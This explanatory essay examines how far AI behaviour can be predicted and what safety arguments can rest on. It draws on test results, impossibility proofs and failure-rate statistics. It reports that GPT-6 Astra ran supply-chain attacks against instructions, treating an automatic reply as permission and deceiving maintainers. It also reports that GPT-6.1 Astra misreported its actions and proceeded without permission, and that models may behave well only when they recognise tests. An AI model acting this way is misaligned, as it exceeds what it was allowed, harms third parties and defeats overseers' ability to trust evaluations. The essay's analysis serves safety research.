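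According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed a supply chain attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

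If Astra's true attack rate is 29.2%, a predictor can expect about 29 attacks in 100 independent runs under the same conditions, with about a 95% chance of between 20 and 38. In ten runs, there is a 97% chance of at least one attack by Astra and a 48% chance of at least one by Sol. The predictor still can't tell which of Astra's runs will include an attack. Predicting "no attack" for every run would be right 71% of the time but would miss every attack.

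The rate also doesn't predict which software the model will choose or what story its invented people will tell. But someone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised under these conditions has enough reason to refuse without knowing either.

Small changes in the conditions can make the rate useless. When AISI rewrote the instructions to put only certain local systems in scope, Astra still attacked simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the rate either way, since a model might be more careful when it suspects a test or more reckless when it thinks nothing is real.

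AISI designed the test around a failure it had already seen. It says information from earlier incidents is valuable for designing such tests, but that finding failures which haven't occurred in previous models "remains an urgent and open technical question".

### Tests that rank the models the other way round

OpenAI had also turned a past incident, the attack on Hugging Face, into a test, and got the opposite ranking. The test is a version of ExploitGym that checks whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results as 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

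Astra stayed within bounds more reliably than Sol in OpenAI's tests but less reliably in AISI's, so predicting either result from the other would have failed. Both sets of results could be correct, because the tests created different incentives to exceed those bounds. OpenAI could also have trained Astra to avoid the kind of failure it had seen in July without removing a tendency to deceive strangers when other methods fail. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings of such attempts, though its more detailed system card described them.

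The software around a model also affects how often it breaks into systems. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to do this during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and tools of its public products. If the rate without them were 48%, such a reduction would bring it below 0.5%. A company running a million such tasks could still expect thousands of incidents.

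### A forecast about a hardened network

The general ability of these models was also hard to predict in the autumn of 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and, unlike its earlier test networks, no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

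This is a clearer failure of forecasting than the Hugging Face incident, because AISI had made a definite claim about a named test with a deadline. The forecast became public at the same time as the result, but AISI had little reason to invent a prediction that made it look wrong. It also had some warning, since it had reported in May that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved both of AISI's existing test networks, one of them for the first time. Those networks had no active defences, so it was reasonable to expect a hardened one to last longer, but it was not obvious how much longer.

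The test differed somewhat from the one AISI had made its prediction about. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. There were also no human defenders, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. AISI might have been right about the network it meant to build. But the older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, so the forecast didn't fail only because of one unusually strong model.

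GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 independent attempts, so a forecaster can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on the same network, but can't apply that figure to a real company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its test showed.

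## Whether exact prediction is provably impossible

AISI's forecast about its hardened network failed, but a better one may have been possible. Only a proof could rule that out, and several researchers have offered proofs that some kinds of prediction are impossible for everyone.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn Vinge's principle into a theorem. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. His argument has five steps.

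1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The proof doesn't mention a domain, and tic-tac-toe shows why it needs one. If an adult opens in a corner against a superintelligence that can only mark squares on the board and always plays perfectly, he knows it will reply in the centre. He would make the same move himself, but this doesn't make him as smart as a superintelligence. Step 3 wrongly treats equal decisions in one game as equal intelligence in general.

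Yampolskiy could answer that he means all of the system's decisions, in every domain. That would meet the tic-tac-toe objection, but the proof would then show only that the system makes at least one decision, in some domain, that the person can't foresee.

Another counterexample is an engineer who runs an exact copy of the system, with the same inputs and random numbers, and reads off its decisions. Her forecasts will be right every time, but she hasn't become any smarter. This doesn't contradict the definition in step 4, which compares the superintelligence with people who have no such help.

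Running a copy has practical limits. The copy must finish before the original acts, so the engineer needs a faster machine or must make the original wait. She also needs to know every input the original will receive. This is easy for a chess engine, whose only input is the position. For an agent on the internet, she would need to know in advance what other people will write to it.

Even without a copy, a person who can't predict every decision may still predict most of them. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can be better than random guessing, and says the limit is most pronounced in novel domains. His proof doesn't specify how many errors to expect, but a minimum can be estimated from a player's results. Suppose an engine wins 90% of its games against a certain opponent, and a weaker player wins 40% by always making the move he expects the engine to make. If no wrong forecast lowers his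 chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, he must average at least five wrong forecasts per game to explain the 50-point gap. In a 40-move game, he could still predict up to 87.5% of the moves correctly. If a single error can lower his chance of winning by all 50 points, he could predict up to 97.5%.

Yampolskiy also suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This can't hold across domains. The difference between an adult and a superintelligence is the same whether they play tic-tac-toe or Go, but the adult would be far more surprised in Go.

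A narrower claim holds despite these objections. If a player is better than a person throughout a domain, and success there depends only on choosing well, that person can't predict all of the player's choices without help. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven but not rigorously, and adds the query "definition of superhuman?".

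Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means completely safe AI will never be possible. The narrower claim doesn't support this conclusion, because a guarantee about a system needn't depend on predicting its actions, as the checkers proof shows.

### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Computability theory, the study of what programs can work out, sets limits that don't depend on which system is more capable. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the given program will eventually stop or run forever.

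*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author promises to look up his own book and do the opposite of what the catalogue lists, so the entry will be wrong either way. A program can make a checker wrong in the same way, by running the checker on its own code and then doing the opposite of the verdict.

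Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any yes-or-no question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly sort every program into the two groups. The theorem applies even to a question as simple as whether a program ever outputs the letter X. It doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is more than 100 lines long.

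In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used these results to argue that no one could reliably contain a superintelligence. They imagine a checker that can tell whether any program will harm people on a given input. They then describe a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people if and only if T stops. A checker that was always right about harm could therefore tell whether any T stops, which Turing proved impossible.

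To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and that at least one harmful action is available to it. They also require the control system to block the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and let it act in every other case. A system that blocks every action it can't verify as safe may prevent all harm, but it fails this test because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem rules out a perfect control system but not a cautious one, although too much caution could make the system useless.

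They also say that a checker would have to simulate the program, but that isn't true of every program. If a program can only print one of ten approved sentences, a checker can see this from the code without running it.

The busy beaver, one of the paper's own examples, shows that a problem can be undecidable in general and still have many solved cases. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts with a blank tape and writes the most marks before stopping of any machine with the same number of working states. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine is a busy beaver, but by 2016 researchers had identified the busy beavers with up to four working states. Larger machines soon become much harder to analyse. The best five-state machine found by then wrote 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, and the best six-state machine wrote more than 10^18,267 marks.

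### Programs that people can check

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas an engineer only has to judge the program she builds. If she starts with parts she has proved safe and combines them only in ways that keep them safe, she will know the result is safe too.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs of this kind but rejected them because they thought a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which systems will be useful and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

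The simplest example in Melo and colleagues' article is a neural network that does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle settle the question by testing all 2^L possible inputs. For a message of 38 characters at eight bits each, that is 2^304, or about 3 × 10^91, which is too many for anyone ever to test.

Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, in which a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved default. The combined system can't give an output that the judge rejects, however capable the network is. But someone still has to write a judge that recognises harmful outputs, which they call the main difficulty. The judge might not recognise what an output would do, just as an eleventh-century householder looking at an air conditioner might not recognise that it would cool the room.

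AI agents create a further problem because they run a model repeatedly. A language model's single answer always ends, since the software cuts it off after a fixed length, but an agent might continue forever and never produce a final output for the judge to examine. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check the agent, but the check could still take too much computation, and the agent could still be unsafe. Melo and colleagues haven't yet applied the method to language models.

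Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this solves only part of the problem. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but no single algorithm can do this for every finite system. He also proves that, under some rules for how programs rewrite themselves, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next version will preserve a safety property.

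That proof assumes an update rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't cover a rule that allows only changes that keep the program safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have lasting certification, but this goes further than his theorem. Still, designing a safe update rule and proving that it works could be extremely hard for a system with broad abilities.

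### Chess on larger boards

Undecidable problems have no general method of solution, however much time is available. Other problems, such as chess, have a method that takes too long to carry out. A computer with enough time and memory could solve chess by working through all its positions.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess on an n-by-n board, any method that can tell who wins from every possible position must take time that grows exponentially with the size of the position. Their version of chess has one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. Fraenkel illustrated exponential growth in a letter to the online magazine Plus (2006). If n is 299, then n² is only 89,401, but 2^n is larger than the estimated number of particles in the observable universe.

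Their proof uses chess positions to represent another game, in which two players take turns changing the values of variables in logical formulas. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) describes the construction, in which each variable has its own small group of chess pieces and a player changes its value by moving a rook. White can force a win at chess exactly when the first player can force a win in the formula game. Researchers already knew that solving the formula game takes exponential time, so solving generalised chess must too.

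Fraenkel stresses that the huge number of positions doesn't explain the difficulty. In nim, players take turns removing any number of tokens from one pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. With 140 piles of up to 140 tokens each, there are 141^140, or about 10^301, possible arrangements. A computer can still find the right move in seconds. It writes the pile sizes in binary, one below another, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

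The difficulty of generalised chess also depends on its drawing rules. Bläser and Czerner (2026) review these results in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*. If the game is drawn after enough moves without progress, as under the fifty-move rule, the problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody has proved that such problems always take exponential time. Banning repeated positions makes chess harder, because players must track the game's whole history. Bläser and Czerner also quote the 1981 proof's caveat that players would struggle to reach its positions from any reasonable start.

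None of this proves that ordinary chess is hard. Fraenkel accepts that the 8-by-8 game might have an easy perfect strategy, though he thinks it unlikely. The theorem is also about perfect play, whereas someone predicting an engine only needs to know what that engine will do. If the engine takes a minute to choose a move, an exact copy on an equally fast computer can predict the move in about a minute.

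### Irreducible systems and coarse predictions

For some systems, there may be no quicker way to get an exact forecast than to run a copy. Stephen Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible. To predict the state of one after a million steps, a predictor has to work through all million. A coin that turns over once a minute is reducible, because a predictor can skip the steps in between.

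Irreducibility is a weaker obstacle than undecidability, because a predictor can still get the answer by waiting for the system to produce it, or sooner by using a faster computer.

Wolfram studied rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random. Wolfram suspected that most of the complicated ones were irreducible.

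Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether a predictor could do better by giving up some detail. They divided the row into blocks, summarised each block with a single value, and looked for a new rule that those summaries followed exactly:

C(A^(Tt)(x)) = B^t(C(x))

Here x is the starting row, C is the summary, and A and B are one step of the original and new rules, respectively. Running the original rule for T × t steps and then summarising the result must give the same row as summarising the starting row and then running the new rule for t steps.

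They found summaries that worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The new rule is sometimes as complicated as the old one, so a working summary doesn't always make a rule easy to predict. For the other 16 rules, they don't know whether no summary exists or they needed more computing power to find one.

Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random, but a summary of it can be easier to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and recorded a 1 only when all three were 1. Taken every three steps, these summaries follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. An unbroken row of 1s therefore loses one cell from each end at every step of rule 128. A row of 21 recorded 1s disappears after 11 of these steps, or 33 steps of rule 146. A predictor can work this out with simple arithmetic, without knowing what the finer pattern will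 look like.

However, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, and the only simple prediction they found for it was much less informative. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, although the sequence can be present at the start. This prediction is a bound, since it rules out one pattern at every later step but doesn't predict which patterns will appear.

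They also built an irreducible system with a more useful summary by combining two independent rules. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. A predictor who ignores the letters can easily forecast the digits. This proves that such systems exist, though in this one the predictable digits are unrelated to the unpredictable letters.

These results weaken a common argument about AI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row, yet a predictor can be certain that it will never produce 01010. So a system's ability to run any program doesn't make everything about it unpredictable. But a predictor can't choose which features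 are simple to predict, and might be able to forecast an AI system's electricity use without knowing whether it will attack another company.

### Bostrom's and Nielsen's replies to Vinge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen both rejected Vinge's view that the world after superhuman intelligence is unknowable. Vinge called the arrival of such intelligence the singularity, and some of his readers defined the singularity as the point after which prediction becomes meaningless. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1997) objected that this definition depends on the observer. If he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity wouldn't occur for him, however fast the world was changing.

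In a later comment, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom gave examples of what people might predict about a superintelligence. He expected it to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction assumes that the superintelligence would want to expand, perhaps because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. It also assumes that such travel is feasible and that nothing would stop it.

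Bostrom also thought that economics might predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. For example, if two of them wanted energy, each might pay more for it when it was scarce. Such predictions require the superintelligences to be independent and to respond rationally to costs. Bostrom also suspected that there might not be several competitors.

His most ambitious argument concerns values. People will create the first superintelligence, or might become it, so they may be able to influence what it values. Its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and predict that the world will settle into the best possible state according to one of those values.

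This is an outcome prediction like the one about the drive to the airport, and it needs similar knowledge. The creators must succeed in giving the system the values they intend, those values must last, and the forecaster's list must include them. Even then, the forecaster may learn very little from the prediction about what the world would look like.

Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that people can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He accepted that their forecasts might become much less reliable, but thought they could at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid. His argument requires no knowledge of a superintelligence's goals, though it assumes that people know the relevant laws well enough, as chemists do with lead and gold.

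Arbital offers what it calls weak evidence for one such limit, that nothing can travel faster than light, and Yampolskiy quotes it too. If faster travel were possible, aliens from a much larger part of the universe could have reached Earth by now, so it would be even harder to explain why nobody has seen any. The limit rules out very little of what a superintelligence might do on Earth, since light could circle the planet more than seven times in a second.

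In a reply to commentators on his idea, Vinge made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This could be true even if Bostrom is right about expansion into space and Nielsen is right about the limits set by physics.

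## What safety arguments can rest on when actions cannot be predicted

People have to decide whether to run an AI system even when they can't predict its actions. They may still be able to argue that it is safe if they know everything it could do, what it is trying to achieve, what it can't do, or how rarely it fails. Each argument needs different evidence.

### What each argument needs

The claim "it will do one of these things" needs a complete list of the system's options, and someone has to check that all of them are acceptable. A program that can print only ten approved sentences meets this condition for a single message. Over 20 messages it can produce 10^20 different sequences, and a series of individually harmless sentences may be harmful. Even a program limited to "yes" and "no" can use 20 answers to pick out one of about a million (2^20) possibilities. The list may also have gaps,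 as OpenAI's did in July 2026, when its agents used a software store as a message board.

Predicting that a system will reach a particular result requires knowing its goal and knowing that it is competent enough to achieve it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has the goal its developers intended, and that it achieves whatever goal it has 90% of the time. If only the intended goal leads to the intended result, the chance of that result is 81%. If the system instead achieves its goal 99.9% of the time, the chance rises only to about 90%.

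To argue that a system cannot do something, we need to know the rules or physical laws that limit every action. We can then ignore the system's goals and intelligence, as when we predict that a chess bishop on a light square will stay on light squares. The difficulty is knowing every way the system could cause the event we want to rule out. Physical laws set firm limits, but these usually leave a great deal of room for harm. Software can set much tighter limits, such as blocking all internet access, but these hold only if the software has no flaw that the system can exploit.

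To claim that a system fails less often than some rate p, a developer needs tests that resemble the system's actual use. The developer doesn't have to understand how the system works or what its goals are, so this is often the easiest safety argument to make about a language model. But the claim allows for some failures, so it is poorly suited to harms that must never happen.

### Counting failures

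If a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A developer who sees no failure in 1,000 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
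|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The actual failure rate could be well below the upper bound, or even zero. But a system that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and would then fail about 100 times in a million uses. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, describes such problems as rare enough for evaluations to miss but common enough to occur in deployment.

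The runs must also be independent. If a developer tries 100 prompts ten times each, and the system either always fails on a given prompt or never does, the 1,000 runs count as only 100, and the upper bound is 3%.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A developer can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely the system was to fail on each. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually get a safe answer, but a developer can find the risk by sampling many answers, or sometimes by reading the probabilities directly from the model.

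The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line. If one prompt in n has a score above ψ, then

log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

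Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.034% and the highest is 1.8%. These values mark roughly the top 1% and the top 0.1% of prompts. Their natural logarithms are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, it will be −2 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and −1 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 13.5% and 37%. The developer would then expect at least one prompt in 100,000 to work more than a third of the time, even though none of the 1,000 tested prompts worked more than 1.8% of the time.

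Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had one Claude model write the requests and measured how likely several others were to comply. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In their main test of forecasts for the worst request, which covered a range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

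The average error in that test was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average.

Most of these tests also measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in other words. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the researchers correctly forecast when the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

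A large number of prompts can be dangerous even if each one rarely works. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

The researchers also tested whether Claude would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They generated 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as one giving Claude the role of a health assistant, and asked it questions with two possible answers. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points for questions on which no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. A model may act differently with real tools than it does when choosing between two written options.

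The method deals only with the difference in scale between testing and use. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and the larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones. They didn't study what happens when users change their requests in response to the model's answers.

### When tests don't resemble use

A small amount of unfamiliar use can outweigh a long record of good results. Suppose a system completes 1,000 test runs without failure on the kinds of task that make up 99% of its use, and nobody knows how it behaves on the other 1%. The highest failure rate consistent with the tests is then about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million uses. Most of that comes from the untested 1%, so more tests of the familiar kind would hardly lower it.

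Risk also grows with the length of a task. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, it will take at least one such action in 0.2% of 20-step tasks and in 18% of 2,000-step tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees who used a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access for some employees.

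A system that can recognise a test causes a more serious problem, because it may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes this warning from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. If a system recognises 990 of 1,000 tests and behaves well in those whatever its real tendencies, only the other ten provide evidence about those tendencies. If it behaves well in all ten, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is 26%. If it recognises every test, the results set no bound on its behaviour in use.

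The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set thresholds beyond which work can't continue. This helps if the recognition shows in a model's written reasoning or behaviour. A model that recognised tests without showing it would also pass this check.

### Predicting where a system works

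An average failure rate also hides differences between one use and the next. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a research programme for predicting when a system's results will be good enough. It does not try to predict exact behaviour, partly because people often want outputs they couldn't have produced themselves. The prediction might cover correctness, safety, cost or anything else measurable about the results.

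In the paper's example, six self-driving cars all have an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road becomes more winding, and another as the fog thickens. The performance of two others follows no obvious pattern. A passenger can use the first car safely by keeping to straight roads, but the average doesn't help anyone decide when to use a car whose failures look random. The paper calls the conditions in which a system should work well enough the system's validity envelope.

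The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor can achieve with a given budget of data and computing:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome, and S is a penalty for the difference between them, such as the squared difference. The minimum is taken over every predictor within the budget, so a system can be unpredictable to one observer but predictable to another with more resources. Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, even the best forecaster will have an average squared error of 0.21.

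A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability has to be weighed against performance. Simple behaviour also doesn't guarantee predictable outcomes. A program that labels every photograph "cat" has completely predictable actions, but forecasting when it will be right requires the ability to recognise cats. In the drive to the airport, by contrast, the outcome is predictable even though the actions aren't.

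People can make these forecasts, the system can estimate its own chance of success, or a separate program called an assessor can learn to predict success from the system's past results. In one test, an assessor predicted whether versions of GPT-3 would succeed at reformatting data. The researchers rejected every task to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success, which removed 46% of the failures and only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the success rate from 55% on all tasks to 69% on those that remained. GPT-3's own estimates were slightly more accurate, but the researchers had to run the model to get them. The paper also warns that training a system to predict its own results may make it worse at its main job, because the two aims can conflict.

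Later work has made the forecasts more general. Zhou and colleagues based theirs on scales that rate what each question demands. The ratings don't depend on which models or people have taken a test, so they stay usable as models improve. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to choose a small set of test questions, so evaluating a model takes less computing.

These assessors work better for common errors than for rare disasters. If a system fails on one task in 1,000, a record of 16,000 tasks contains only about 16 failures to learn from, and it contains no examples of a kind of failure that has never happened.

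### Narrowing the domain

Developers can make a system's options easier to list by removing some, but this also makes the system less useful. An agent with live internet access can look up current information, install software and deal with other people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends that developers train their most advanced models without live access. The agents must then rely on stored copies of the internet, which may be out of date, and can't practise on real websites. Each replacement service also adds new options. OpenAI therefore recommends attacking everything a model can reach during training, including the stored copies, to look for weaknesses.

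A system that only answers questions can do much less directly, because someone else has to carry out its advice. But it can still influence the reader, and a reader who follows a plan without understanding it may cause the same harm as an agent that acts by itself.

Yudkowsky's example of a system with a narrow enough domain is an oracle that reports only whether a statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. A designer could have the system write a proof, let a small, trusted program check it, and show people only the verdict. A "yes" would then be reliable regardless of the system's goals. The system could still withhold proofs, so the lack of a "yes" wouldn't show that no proof exists.

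Such an oracle could settle some famous mathematical problems, but mathematicians wouldn't see the proofs, which are often more useful than the answers. Users couldn't ask it most practical questions, such as whether a drug is safe or whether a company should hire someone. Few developers would pay for a powerful system and use it only for this.

Even this design assumes that the verdict is the system's only way to affect the world. Arbital warns that relying on such an assumption violates its "Omni Test", which requires a design to remain safe even if the system had unlimited knowledge and power. Almost any useful machine would fail this test. A developer whose design fails can still list every point where the safety argument depends on the system's options being narrow, so that others know where to look for a mistake.

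### Why engineers can rely on bounds

Engineers already build safe things without predicting exactly how they will be used. A bridge designer works out the greatest load the bridge is likely to carry, makes it considerably stronger than that, and posts a weight limit. She doesn't need to know where each lorry will be at a given time. On this view, safety arguments about AI need only good bounds and generous margins, and Vinge's principle is irrelevant.

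The usual reply is that steel, unlike a more capable system, doesn't search for exceptions. If vibration sets the dials of a padlock with 10,000 combinations at random once, the chance that it opens is one in 10,000, and an engineer might reasonably ignore it. A thief looking for the right combination can try all 10,000 and is certain to open the same lock.

Backup safeguards are also less reliable against an agent that searches for flaws. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, both will fail once in a million times, provided their failures are independent. But an agent that can keep trying may get past one safeguard and then work on the other, or find a single flaw that defeats both. Researchers likewise found KataGo's weakness only when they trained a program to look for one.

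Some bounds hold even when an opponent searches for a way past them. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about ten trillion years to get through them all. Engineers can therefore protect a system against an intelligent opponent, provided that the known mechanics leave no shortcut. In practice, attackers often look for a copy of the key, as OpenAI's agents did when they found exposed passwords.

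The reply is weaker when applied to a system that has no reason to look for exceptions. But many ordinary tasks provide a reason, since an agent that can't finish its work within the limits may start testing them. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment, so that it can find flaws before a model finds them during a training run. If these models fail to break out, that is good evidence about them but weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

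### Approving a successor

A developer who approves a more capable model can't base the decision on a list of its future actions. According to Arbital, the same limit applies to any agent that designs its own replacement. By Vinge's principle, the agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what its successor will observe, think or do.

The agent can still approve a general rule about all those actions. For a chess program, the rule might be that for every position and every move, if the program makes that move in that position, the move is legal. An engineer can prove this by passing each move through a legality check, without knowing which moves the program will choose. Logicians call "for every" a quantifier, and Arbital's principle is that a successor's observations, thoughts and actions should appear only inside such statements.

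Checking whether a chess move is legal is easy, but nobody has a similar check for whether an action in the world is safe. The successor would also have to keep using such a check, including when it designs its own successor. An agent that demands mathematical proof also faces a limit related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A consistent system of reasoning that includes arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent can't fully vouch for a successor that reasons by the same rules.

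Without proof, small risks add up. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 generations is about 39%. If a faulty successor approves the next design, later approvals may be less reliable than the first.

A good record for one model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want. It deceived users more often about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Testing the new model separately let OpenAI find these problems and cancel the planned release.

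Separate tests take time, and people may have less time for them if AI systems do more of the research. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that AI systems should not improve themselves fully autonomously until they can do so safely.

### What developers now claim

Developers increasingly present their arguments as safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing an unacceptable risk, so a safety case needn't claim that nothing will go wrong.

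For a time, developers could base safety arguments on what their models were unable to do. When AISI planned its research on safety cases, it argued that ability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. This argument rests on tests instead of known mechanics. It gets weaker as models improve, and a test can miss an ability that nobody has managed to bring out.

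In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on their most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

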